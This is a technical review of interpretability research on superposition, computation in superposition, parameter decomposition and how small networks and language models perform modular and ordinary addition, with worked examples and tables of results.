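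Sparse autoencoders build in the toy model's assumption that features are sparse and correspond to single directions. They return a sparse sum of directions whatever structure the activations have, so obtaining one does not confirm that the network is organized that way. Interventions on these directions are better evidence because they could have failed. They show that many dictionary directions have the effects their interpretations predict, but not that the model computes in terms of these directions. Templeton and colleagues were fairly convinced that features and superposition are a useful theory in practice, but thought the theory had not been tested much.

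In Knuuttila and Morgan's terms, researchers mostly concretized and situated the toy model. They concretized it by turning the abstract notion of a feature into a dictionary entry, which depends on the dictionary's size and the sparsity penalty. They also had to fit a new dictionary to each model, which situated it. This falls short of the Galilean ideal because nobody replaced the sparse, one-directional description with a more accurate one and then showed how much difference that made. Transcoders extended the description from stored features to the computations between them, which the 2022 model had barely covered.

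## Toy models of networks that compute in superposition

The 2022 toy model stores features and reads them back, but a language model also has to compute new features from old ones. Elhage and colleagues partly addressed this by training a network to output the absolute value of each input. Computing |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) takes two neurons per input, so a network with fewer neurons has to share them between inputs. But each input had its own entry in the input vector, so the network never had to compute with features that already overlapped. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues found the same limitation in the other toy models they reviewed in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), and designed networks without it.

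### Every pairwise AND from shared neurons

Their basic task starts with *m* features, each either present (1) or absent (0), with at most *s* present at once. For every pair of features, the network must compute whether both are present (logical AND). One neuron can do this for one pair, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. But with one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons.

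Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. Each neuron outputs one less than the number of features present in its subset, or 0 if none are. To read the AND of two features, one averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both.

For example, suppose four neurons connect to both A and B, with subsets {A, B, C}, {A, B, D}, {A, B, E} and {A, B, F}. The average should be 1 if A and B are both present and 0 otherwise.

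| Features present | Neuron outputs | Average | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| A, C, D | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The errors are interference, which grows as more features are present and shrinks as more neurons contribute to the average. The network needs fewer neurons because it reuses each one for many pairs of features. The first neuron also helps to read "A and C" and "B and C", and a neuron that connects to 100 features helps with 4,950 pairs.

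The networks may make errors, but every reading must be within a fixed ε of the right answer on every permitted input. This is stricter than the 2022 toy model, whose training only made the average error small, and only after a ReLU had removed negative interference. If each input has its own entry, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of log *m*. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the theorem for a single layer gives roughly √m/ε² neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. (The paper's abstract gives the larger figure of m^(2/3), which matches the theorem for deep networks.)

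The logarithmic factors are large. The proof for separate inputs uses a width proportional to (log m)⁸/ε², and for a million features, (ln m)⁸ is over a billion. Fewer neurons may be enough. The theorem describes how the required width grows, but it is little help in estimating the capacity of an actual layer.

In deep networks, errors from one layer feed into the next and can grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate the AND layers with layers that reduce interference. The resulting network can imitate a deep logical circuit on all but a negligible fraction of inputs, as long as few features are present at each stage. If language models do something similar, small disturbances to their activations should have little effect on the output. Experiments on GPT-2 small found plateaus where the output barely changes, which Hänni and colleagues count as weak evidence that language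 models do this.

They also proved that one can read every pairwise AND from the neurons of a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights. A probe can therefore detect a concept that the network never uses. For the same reason, they advise caution about how many features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary the network uses.

### How many features a network can compute

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves limits that apply to any such design. It considers a network that can be made to compute any list of *m′* logical functions from a certain class by setting its weights. The weights must then contain enough information to specify the list.

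Reordering features is the simplest case. A million features have 1,000,000! possible orders, so specifying one takes about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, that requires about 2.3 million weights, or a square matrix with about 1,520 rows. To reorder m′ features, a network with square weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. A similar argument applies to pairwise ANDs, and the bound holds even if the network is allowed some errors.

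Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to this limit. When the number of features present at once is fixed, these networks use about √m′ log m′ neurons to compute *m′* pairwise ANDs without error in a constant number of layers. Under the limit, *n* neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n such features, far fewer than the exponentially many that *n* dimensions can store.

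This does not conflict with the networks that read all pairwise ANDs from fewer neurons. Computing all pairs is a single fixed task, so the weights do not need to encode a particular choice of pairs.

The lower bound on the number of bits assumes nothing about activation functions or connections, so it needs no later correction for attention or normalization. It does idealize the task, by assuming that the network must compute an arbitrary list of ANDs. Nobody knows whether a language model has to compute anything like that.

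These results leave out constants. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates them for random feature directions, random combinations of *k* present features, and a separate output unit for each AND. For a million features with 20 present, its formulas for pairwise ANDs give between about 3,200 and 5,400 dimensions, depending on how one sets the units' thresholds and on whether one wants the expected number of errors to vanish or every output to be right with high probability. That is not much more than the roughly 3,100 dimensions that Vompa's formula gives for reading the features alone. But these figures cover only the stored vector, and with a unit for each pair, the network would also need about 500 billion output units.

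A mathematician chose the weights of all these networks or drew them at random, and training might produce different weights. Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their techniques, which gives each output its own channel that overlaps with the others, in small networks after ordinary training. For a time there seemed to be a second trained example.

### A toy network without the phenomenon

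In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues introduced a toy model of what they called compressed computation, which appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. Each of its 100 inputs is nonzero with some small probability and, when nonzero, is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix W_E maps the inputs to a 1,000-entry vector. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons adds its result to that vector, and the transpose of W_E maps the sum to 100 outputs. For each input x, the target output is x + ReLU(x). Since the vector already contains x, the neurons seem to have only the ReLU part left to compute.

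A network that shares no neurons could compute 50 of the functions perfectly and ignore the other 50. The expected squared error for an ignored input, when it is nonzero, is

½ ∫₀¹ x² dx = 1/6,

so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or about 0.0833. The trained network had a lower loss on sparse inputs, which suggested that it was computing in superposition.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the random matrix. One of them, Stefan Heimersheim, had also worked on the original model. The columns of W_E are not exactly perpendicular, so W_EᵀW_E is not the identity matrix *I* but I − M, where *M* contains small errors. The path around the neurons therefore delivers x − Mx instead of *x*, and to reach the target the neurons have to supply

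ReLU(x) + Mx.

The second term mixes the inputs together, and nobody had meant it to be part of the task. Bhagat and colleagues built an equivalent one-layer network in which they could set *M* directly, and ran several tests:

- With *M* set to zero, the trained network no longer beat 0.0833 on sparse inputs.
- With a random *M* whose entries had a standard deviation of 0.02, the advantage returned. A symmetric random matrix matched the original results almost exactly.
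- Larger entries in *M* lowered the loss further, up to a standard deviation of about 0.03. Beyond that, the loss rose again.
- A network trained with *M* went straight back to the 0.0833 level when the researchers continued its training without *M*. So *M* was not merely helping training to find a good way of computing the ReLUs.

The weights also suggested that the trained neurons lowered the loss by approximating the unintended mixing. The directions that the 50 neurons read and write lay mostly in the 50-dimensional space where *M* has its largest positive effects. A network that Bhagat and colleagues built by hand from a factorization of *M* alone also had a loss below 0.0833.

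When inputs were frequently nonzero, the network beat the baseline by computing about half the functions with one neuron each and giving the other outputs a constant offset.

The "probably" in the title is fair, because the hand-built network had a higher loss than the trained one and its weights looked different. The figure of 0.0833 is also exact only when *M* is zero, and the researchers did not work out what a network without sharing could achieve when *M* is not zero. But this problem does not affect the test with *M* set to zero, which is the most damaging result for the original interpretation.

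So a toy model can lack the phenomenon that people use it to study, even when they know its data, its task and all its weights. Researchers had inferred a mechanism from a low loss that another mechanism could also produce. In McMullin's terms, this was a causal idealization in which the artificial situation had an extra cause that nobody had noticed. The episode removes one apparent example of trained networks computing in superposition, but it is not evidence that they never do.

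### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Braun and colleagues presented the network alongside a new method, attribution-based parameter decomposition. The method works directly on the network's weights, unlike sparse autoencoders and transcoders, and is designed to split the weights into parts that each do one job.

In its current form, the method writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ,

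where Δ is a remainder that training keeps small. Each component u_c v_cᵀ reads the activations along one direction, *v*_c, and writes the result along another, *u*_c. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, which superposition requires. An auxiliary network estimates how important each component is at each position in the text. Training favours components that are rarely important, and checks that removing the unimportant ones hardly changes the network's output.

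The method requires that researchers be able to remove unimportant components in any combination without changing the output. Removing them all together is not a sufficient test, because two components that each affect the output could cancel each other out. Worse, a decomposition could pass that test and reveal nothing about the network if it contained a made-up component for each training text that reproduced the right output for that text only.

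*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* describes a version that samples combinations at random, since nobody can try them all. This version could handle slightly larger and more complex networks than the original method. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added an adversary that searches for the most damaging combinations, and called the result VPD. They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out only the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back.

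The decomposition had about 10,000 active components, with an average of 205 important at any one position. Many components responded to recognizable kinds of text. The same method worked on both attention and MLP layers, and some attention components spanned several heads. This partly fills the gap that the attention-only work left in 2021.

How closely the components reproduce the model depends on the test. The original model had a loss of 2.71, compared with 2.72 when every component was present and only the remainder was missing. With only the components rated as at all important, the loss was 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training computation. The adversary's removals did much more harm, changing the output distribution by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40 after 320 steps. Removing combinations of supposedly unimportant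 components can therefore still wreck the model's output.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited one component by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with the letter "o". The edit worked, with some side effects. A conventional adjustment to the same matrix did better on both of their measures of side effects when trained on 947 examples, but on only one when trained on ten. They chose the task because it seemed to involve few components, so the result shows that a prediction from the weights can succeed, but not how often.

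The post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Results from other groups have been less encouraging. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) compared VPD with their own method on one matrix from each of three models. They gave a language model four texts that activated one component and one that activated another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

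| Model | VPD | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

Their method ties each component to a feature of the activations and trains the components to reproduce the output of their own matrix. It omits the training terms that VPD uses to try to make components independently removable, because these had mixed or negative effects in the researchers' tests. Omitting them gives up part of what was supposed to distinguish a real mechanism from a convenient description. The method that scaled is thus closer to a dictionary of features, and Cao and colleagues treat transcoders as a special case of it.

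Qwen3.5-27B appears to be the largest model to which any related method has been applied. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximated one of the model's matrices as a product of two matrices with mostly zero entries. They distinguish their method from parameter decomposition, and it does not require that only a few components matter on each input. In their single-matrix experiments, the original form of VPD did not reproduce the models accurately enough for a fair comparison of circuits.

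Both groups also decomposed every attention and MLP matrix of GPT-2 small. The decompositions of larger models, including one with 8 billion parameters, each cover only one matrix.

### Weights that connect features by accident

Bushnaq and colleagues do not want a decomposition to resist the adversary completely, because the adversary can exploit random interference in otherwise idle parts of the network. A decomposition that excluded every such effect might also exclude short descriptions that are right for practical purposes. The same interference also complicates attempts to interpret a network from its weights.

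Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, at 120 degrees to one another, and only has to copy them. The ideal table of connections between features would have 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, but the actual table, WᵀW, has −0.5 in place of each 0. Copying requires no suppression, yet someone reading this table would conclude that each feature suppresses the other two. If two features are active at 0.8, each is wrongly read as 0.4. The −0.5 entries are interference weights, which affect the output but either increase the loss or leave it unchanged.

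In a larger network, the same thing happens to any connection between two sets of features in superposition. To study this, Olah and colleagues reinterpreted the 2022 toy model, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They removed each entry of WᵀW in turn and measured the change in loss to find which ones help. They then compared these entries with the weights from dictionary features to next tokens in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer transformer.

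The distribution of the toy model's weights resembled that of the weights for a Hebrew text feature. When Olah and colleagues trained the toy model twice from different random starts, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in the two runs were unrelated. A comparison of two transformers had given a similar result.

In other ways the toy model was too easy. For the transformer's base64 feature, the useful weights and the apparent interference weights overlap in size, so discarding small weights would not separate them. To reproduce this, the researchers replaced copying with a more complicated task and used different matrices for storing and reading. They had trouble finding settings that worked, and the resemblance did not last when they trained the network to convergence. They had also stopped training the simpler toy model early because it matched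 the transformer better that way. Because they chose the settings to produce the resemblance, the resemblance is only suggestive evidence that interference explains what they saw in the transformer. They ask readers to treat the whole note as preliminary and have low confidence in its claims.

The principled tests take far too much computation for a large model. Ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections between them, and Olah and colleagues worry that they will eventually need billions of features. Measures that take less computation, such as the average size of a weight's effect, did fairly well in the toy model for keeping the most important weights. Attribution graphs mostly avoid the problem because few features are active on any one prompt, but Olah and colleagues think the problem may be the fundamental bottleneck for describing a whole network.

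Interference weights may not be safe to discard. One hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Olah and colleagues think alignment researchers can quite likely ignore these weights, but say they are not fully convinced.

These toy models also raise a difficulty for parameter decomposition, which assumes that a network's weights are a sum of parts. Suppose two features lie in opposite directions along one dimension, and the network must double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both, but two separate doubling mechanisms would add up to a weight of 4. One could call the shared weight a single component, but this becomes less natural when the directions overlap only partly and the features share only some of their weights.

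### Computation restored, but not yet in a language model

Theorists have put computation back into the toy model, along with overlapping inputs and many layers, but they still assume that few features are present at once, and usually that each is either present or absent. Hänni and colleagues say further work should relax both assumptions, among others, which makes their plan Galilean. They also consider it an open question whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

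Progress has stalled on extending this work from designed networks to trained ones. None of the experiments described here identifies one of these constructions inside a language model.

Parameter decomposition took the opposite approach, starting with trained weights and real text, but its whole-network results are limited to small models. Even for these models, Bushnaq and colleagues have a graph of which components influence which, but nobody can calculate the model's output from that graph alone. For that, they would have to explain how components combine inside the MLP neurons, and their work on this is still preliminary.

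## From modular addition to arithmetic in language models

Researchers have a much fuller account of one small network whose method was learned in training rather than designed by a mathematician. The network adds two numbers modulo 113, meaning that it gives the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. Language models can also add, so researchers can check whether they use the same method.

### A network that adds angles

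Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one attention layer and an MLP layer of 512 neurons. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for 40,000 passes. The network soon got every training pair right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

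The method it learned is easiest to see on a 12-hour clock, where addition is modulo 12. Each number *n* sits at the angle *wn*, where *w* is 30 degrees, and has the coordinates cos(wn) and sin(wn). To add *a* and *b*, one combines their coordinates using two trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 8 and 6, the angles are 240 and 180 degrees. The first identity gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, and the second gives (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. These are the coordinates of the point at 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock, which matches 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. Each possible answer *c* receives the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for 2, 0.87 for 1 and 3, and −1 for 8.

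With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbouring answers are about 3 degrees apart, so the right answer would score 1 and the answers next to it 0.998. The network separates them better by using five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and its neighbours score about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing waves of particular frequencies from the network's output scores. Removing any of the five key frequencies made the loss much worse, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70 per cent. They also found ten directions in the MLP activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, and removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than random guessing. The description therefore predicts the right answers better than the full network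 does, which is rare in interpretability, and what it leaves out seems to be mostly noise.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this method the clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*, and found that a small change to the network can produce a different algorithm. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with constant attention, which always gives both numbers the same weight. The clock algorithm has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which ordinary attention makes possible. A network with constant attention can only add the coordinates before its MLP layer.

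In the pizza algorithm, the network works with the midpoint between the two numbers. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, at 210 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 420 degrees, which is the same as 60, so the answer is again 2. All pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on the line through 1 and 7, like points along the middle of two opposite pizza slices. ReLU neurons can approximate the doubling because they can easily compute absolute values, and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The score for an answer *c* is

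|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, is zero for numbers directly opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint of 8 and 2 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 9 and 3, although the two sums differ. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close, and the network compensates by using several circles. One network with constant attention was right 33 per cent of the time with one circle and 91 per cent with three. A clock network with three circles made no errors.

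Zhong and colleagues could therefore tell the algorithms apart by their outputs. When they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the clock formula 75 per cent. They then gradually varied the strength of attention and found a sharp transition between the two algorithms, at a higher attention strength in wider networks. Some networks may use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

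Adding layers, one of the first steps towards a realistic network, raised another problem for the original account because it made the known algorithms rarer. By a strict criterion, only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 10 per cent of those with two layers, 12 per cent with three and 6 per cent with four. Zhong and colleagues left the non-circular networks for later study.

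### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same general procedure. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem. Among the numbers from 0 to 90, for example, only 10 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. A prime such as 113 has no factors to use in this way. Instead, each of the network's circles favours a group of answers that are close together on that circle, and only the right answer is in the favoured group on every circle.

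The theory predicts that the number of circles a network needs grows only as the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this for prime and composite moduli. They also tested their description of neurons on transformers and plain MLPs with up to four layers.

Many of the same researchers later made a stronger claim. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) say that the pure clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. They examined two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one of each type, and found that in both, the inputs to all the neurons that share a frequency formed the disc of midpoints that the pizza algorithm uses. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results.

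These findings are compatible with the earlier measurements because Zhong and colleagues compared the networks' final scores, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the inputs to the neurons. Two networks can use the same geometry at one stage and still differ in how their outputs depend on the distance between the two numbers. Much of the disagreement is about how closely two networks must match to count as using the same algorithm.

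*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) supports part of the common picture, reporting that each neuron in a trained two-layer network settles on a single frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) limits that picture by showing that the neuron in a one-neuron network need not settle on a single frequency, so the task alone does not force this structure.

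### Four accounts of ordinary addition

Language models learn to add from text, and ordinary sums, unlike modular ones, do not wrap around. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, nevertheless found waves in GPT-2-XL after further training on addition. In their example of 15 + 93, a wave with a period of 2 favours even numbers, one with a period of 10 favours numbers ending in 8, and a very long one favours numbers near 108. The sum of the three waves is highest at 108, the correct answer.

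Zhou and colleagues then found that removing short waves from the MLP outputs, or long waves from the attention outputs, did not reduce accuracy. They concluded that MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention layers mainly find its remainders. When the same network was trained on addition from scratch, it had no such waves and was less accurate, but giving it number vectors from a pre-trained model made it perfectly accurate. The precise method therefore depended on a representation of numbers that the model had learned from general text.

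In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe that representation as a helix made of a straight line for the number's size and circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. To test this in GPT-J, they gave the model a sum with one number changed, then replaced the activations for that number with a helix fitted to the original number. This raised the right answer's score by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the original activations and 3.1 for a polynomial curve. The helix did less well on some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so the models may also represent numbers in other ways.

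Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating these helices, as in the clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two numbers to the last position, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Their main evidence for the clock is that the activations at the last position match the helix for a + b. But the pizza algorithm also ends with a point whose angle represents the sum, although its distance from the centre varies, so the match is better evidence that the models compute this representation of the sum than that they use the clock to do it.

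*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics, each carried out by particular neurons, rather than with a single algorithm. One late-layer neuron, for example, favours the outputs "5", "05" and "005". The paper classifies it under two heuristics, one about the digits of the result and one about results between 4 and 6.

Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. Together, these are enough to determine the sum. For example, if the first path places 15 + 93 between 103 and 112 and the second gives a last digit of 8, the sum must be 108.

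| Work | Models | Main method | Account of addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-2-XL, 1.5 billion parameters, 99.7% accurate after further training | Filtering waves out of layer outputs | Long waves for size, short waves for remainders |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J (80.5% accurate), Pythia-6.9B (77.2%), Llama-3.1-8B (98.0%) | Replacing activations with fitted curves | Rotation of helices |
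| *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* | Largely the same models as Kantamneni and Tegmark | Classifying single neurons | Many separate heuristics |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Attribution graphs | Parallel paths for rough size and last digit |

### Six months after August

The closest test of the toy account so far uses modular questions, such as which month is six months after August. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B first computes 6 + 8 = 14 by ordinary addition and then converts 14 into February. It does the same for weekdays and hours. Although the model represents the months on a circle, it does not add modulo 12 by moving around that circle.

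They showed this by moving activations between prompts. When they inserted activations from the question about August into an unrelated addition prompt, Llama tended to output 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the month questions, these swaps produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 per cent of the time and never produced a month. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but they led to different numbers in the addition prompt, a difference that addition modulo 12 would have erased. The circle of months did not reappear at the last position until several layers after the addition.

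The waves from the toy network did appear, but with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers, and not 12. The AI company Goodfire works through 6 + 8 in an explainer on this mechanism. On the circle with a period of 5, 6 is at 1, 8 is at 3, and their sum is at 4. On the circle with a period of 10, the sum is also at 4. Both 4 and 14 fit these results, so the model needs a longer period to distinguish them.

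Feucht and colleagues traced most of this computation to 28 neurons in a single MLP layer, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons there. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while zeroing all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons form separate groups, one for each period, much as the neurons in the toy network group by frequency.

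This result covers only one model, and Feucht and colleagues did not study how Llama turns 14 into February. They could change the answers by altering the waves directly, but only when they made the waves ten times stronger than normal, so other features may contribute to the sum.

### Whether the accounts conflict

The 28 neurons suggest how the heuristics and the waves could fit together. Two of them have a period of 2. One responds when an even number is added to an odd one, and the other when both numbers are even. Each follows a simple heuristic, and together they produce the wave with a period of 2. Removing them shifts probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* may therefore describe individual parts of a mechanism that the other researchers describe as a whole. But the neurons are divided into groups that jointly compute a sum, which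 is more orderly than one would expect from a loose collection of rules.

Haiku's two paths resemble the way GPT-2-XL divides the computation, since finding the last digit of a sum is the same as adding modulo 10. This is only a resemblance, because none of these studies compared the two models directly.

One disagreement is harder to explain as a difference in level of detail. Zhou and colleagues attribute the remainders mainly to attention layers, whereas Feucht and colleagues found that MLP neurons compute them. Both findings could be correct, because the two models have different architectures and Zhou and colleagues trained theirs further on addition. There is a more direct conflict between the claim that language models use no definite algorithm and the claim that they use the clock, since both concern largely the same models.

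Accounts of addition differ because researchers studied different networks with different methods, and several researchers have tried to replace these accounts with a single explanation. None of this is multiple-models idealization, in which scientists keep inconsistent models on purpose, as Weisberg's weather forecasters do. The accounts have partly converged, but on a way of adding that differs from the toy network's.

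### Steps that researchers skipped

Several features of the toy account also appear in language models: the circles, the small number of frequencies, the groups of neurons that share a frequency, and the addition within each group. Unlike the toy model, Llama does not compute the sum of two numbers directly in the task's modulus. Language models also need some record of a number's overall size, which modular addition does not require.

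Researchers relaxed some of the toy network's assumptions while keeping the networks small, by adding layers and replacing prime moduli with composite ones. They have only begun to relax the assumption of a single task. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) trained small models on modular addition and subtraction in several artificial languages, and found that a few waves still accounted for how the models solved both operations.

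Replacing modular addition with ordinary addition can completely change the explanation of how a transformer does the task. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on ordinary multi-digit addition. The model processed the digits in parallel streams and used different algorithms for different digit positions.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) examined models trained on addition from scratch and found that the way numbers are divided into tokens also affects the representation a model learns. If a model writes a long answer as several three-digit tokens, it has to compute each token as a sum modulo 1,000, and circles appear. If the whole answer is one token, several strategies work, and the representation depends on the training procedure.

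The assumption that training runs to completion has received the least attention. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on about 3,800 examples, repeated thousands of times, with a penalty on large weights, and analysed the finished network. They then used what they had learned to measure earlier stages of training, and found that the wave-based method had formed gradually before accuracy suddenly rose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that such measures typically depend on first understanding the finished mechanism. Nanda and colleagues warned that theirs were specific to small networks on one task.

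In these studies, researchers went almost directly from toy networks that do only arithmetic to language models that had already learned arithmetic from text. None of them gradually mixed other text into the toy network's training, or stopped that training early, to see when its method changed. Researchers therefore cannot say which of the many differences between the two kinds of model leads Llama to add in decimal even when the question is about months.

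## Several toy models of how features are represented

Llama represents the months on a circle, which does not fit the 2022 toy model of superposition. Features in the toy model occur independently and overlap only because there are more features than dimensions, so nothing in it would put the months in calendar order. Researchers have since built other toy models of feature representation, and they still use the original. Feature representation is therefore the best candidate in interpretability for multiple-models idealization, provided that the models really contradict one another and that researchers intend to keep using them.

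Some alternatives differ from the original model only in detail. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes features as competing for a capacity limited by the number of dimensions. Its map of which features a network represents, and when, differs from the original paper's, but the two match on three qualitative points. Other toy models change the explanation.

### Features that share a neuron by accident

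In 2023, Lecomte and colleagues proposed that neurons can become polysemantic, meaning they respond to several features, even when a layer has more neurons than features. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* summarizes their argument that random starting weights cause a constant fraction of features to collide, and that influences during training, such as noise and regularization (a penalty on large values), lead to polysemantic neurons.

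A rough calculation, which is not theirs, shows why having at least one neuron per feature may not prevent this. If 1,000 features each settle on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about 63 per cent of them share a neuron with another feature. With 10,000 neurons, about 10 per cent still do.

Polysemantic neurons are poor evidence that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by the overlap of feature directions, not by what neurons respond to. Suppose a layer of two neurons stores one feature along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere because their directions are perpendicular.

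Comparing networks might separate the two causes. Elhage and colleagues noted that if features were grouped into neurons at random, researchers could detect polysemantic neurons by checking whether the same features share a neuron in different models. In their toy model, however, correlations between features strongly influenced the grouping.

### Training examples as features

Henighan and colleagues kept the 2022 equation but trained the network on a fixed set of examples instead of fresh data. The data had 10,000 features, each absent 99.9 per cent of the time, and in the main experiments the network had two dimensions to store them in.

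With few training examples, the feature directions were scattered irregularly, but the stored vectors of the examples formed a regular polygon. The network had given each example its own direction, as if it were a feature. Examples suit superposition well because each is as rare as a feature can be and no two occur together. With many thousands of examples, the network instead stored five of the real features as a pentagon and largely left out the rest. At intermediate numbers of examples, the error on new data rose before it fell, a pattern known as double descent.

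Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the three regimes, but his networks switched to real features at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. Nobody found out why. He also found that the switch came once each feature appeared about ten times in the training set. At this sparsity, that takes about 10,000 examples, which is between the two figures. When he included one example five times in a set of 30,000, the network stored it alongside four real features.

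Marius Hobbhahn found double descent in further toy settings, including networks with different loss functions. In *More findings on memorization and double descent*, he suggests that understanding memorization might help researchers detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that particular inputs trigger. Henighan and colleagues say the most obvious open question is whether any of this applies to real models.

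### Whether it matters where the directions point

Engels and colleagues (ICLR 2025) found circles in language models for the days of the week and the months, and treated each circle as one two-dimensional feature. They required such a feature to pass two tests, which the explainer *Feature Manifolds* identifies as the separability index and the ε-mixture index. Roughly, the feature must not split into independent parts, and it must not be a mixture of simpler features that occur at different times. A plane with a text's length on one axis and its politeness on the other fails the first test if the two vary independently. A circle passes both because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

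Jake Mendel (2024) argued in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* that such findings expose a gap in the superposition hypothesis. Suppose one researcher understands an activation space completely and explains it to another, who has to build a working copy. According to the hypothesis, it should be enough to describe each feature, say when it is active, and tell the second researcher to assign the features nearly perpendicular directions at random. But the copy would lose the order of the days and the tendency of related features to lie close together. The first researcher could hand over the actual list of directions, but Mendel counts this as cheating because nobody understands what such a list contains.

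Mendel conceded that a sophisticated version of the hypothesis might also specify the correlations between features. One commenter objected to this concession because the full set of correlations between directions fixes everything about their arrangement except its overall rotation, so this version would leave nothing unexplained. The commenter thought the evidence did refute a narrower version, in which only the total interference on a feature matters, not which features cause it.

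One of Engels's co-authors added that clear circles were rare. The team had grouped dictionary features with similar directions and plotted the activations that each group could reconstruct. Of about 2,000 groups from the language model Mistral-7B, only those for days and months seemed clearly interesting, although the method may have missed other shapes.

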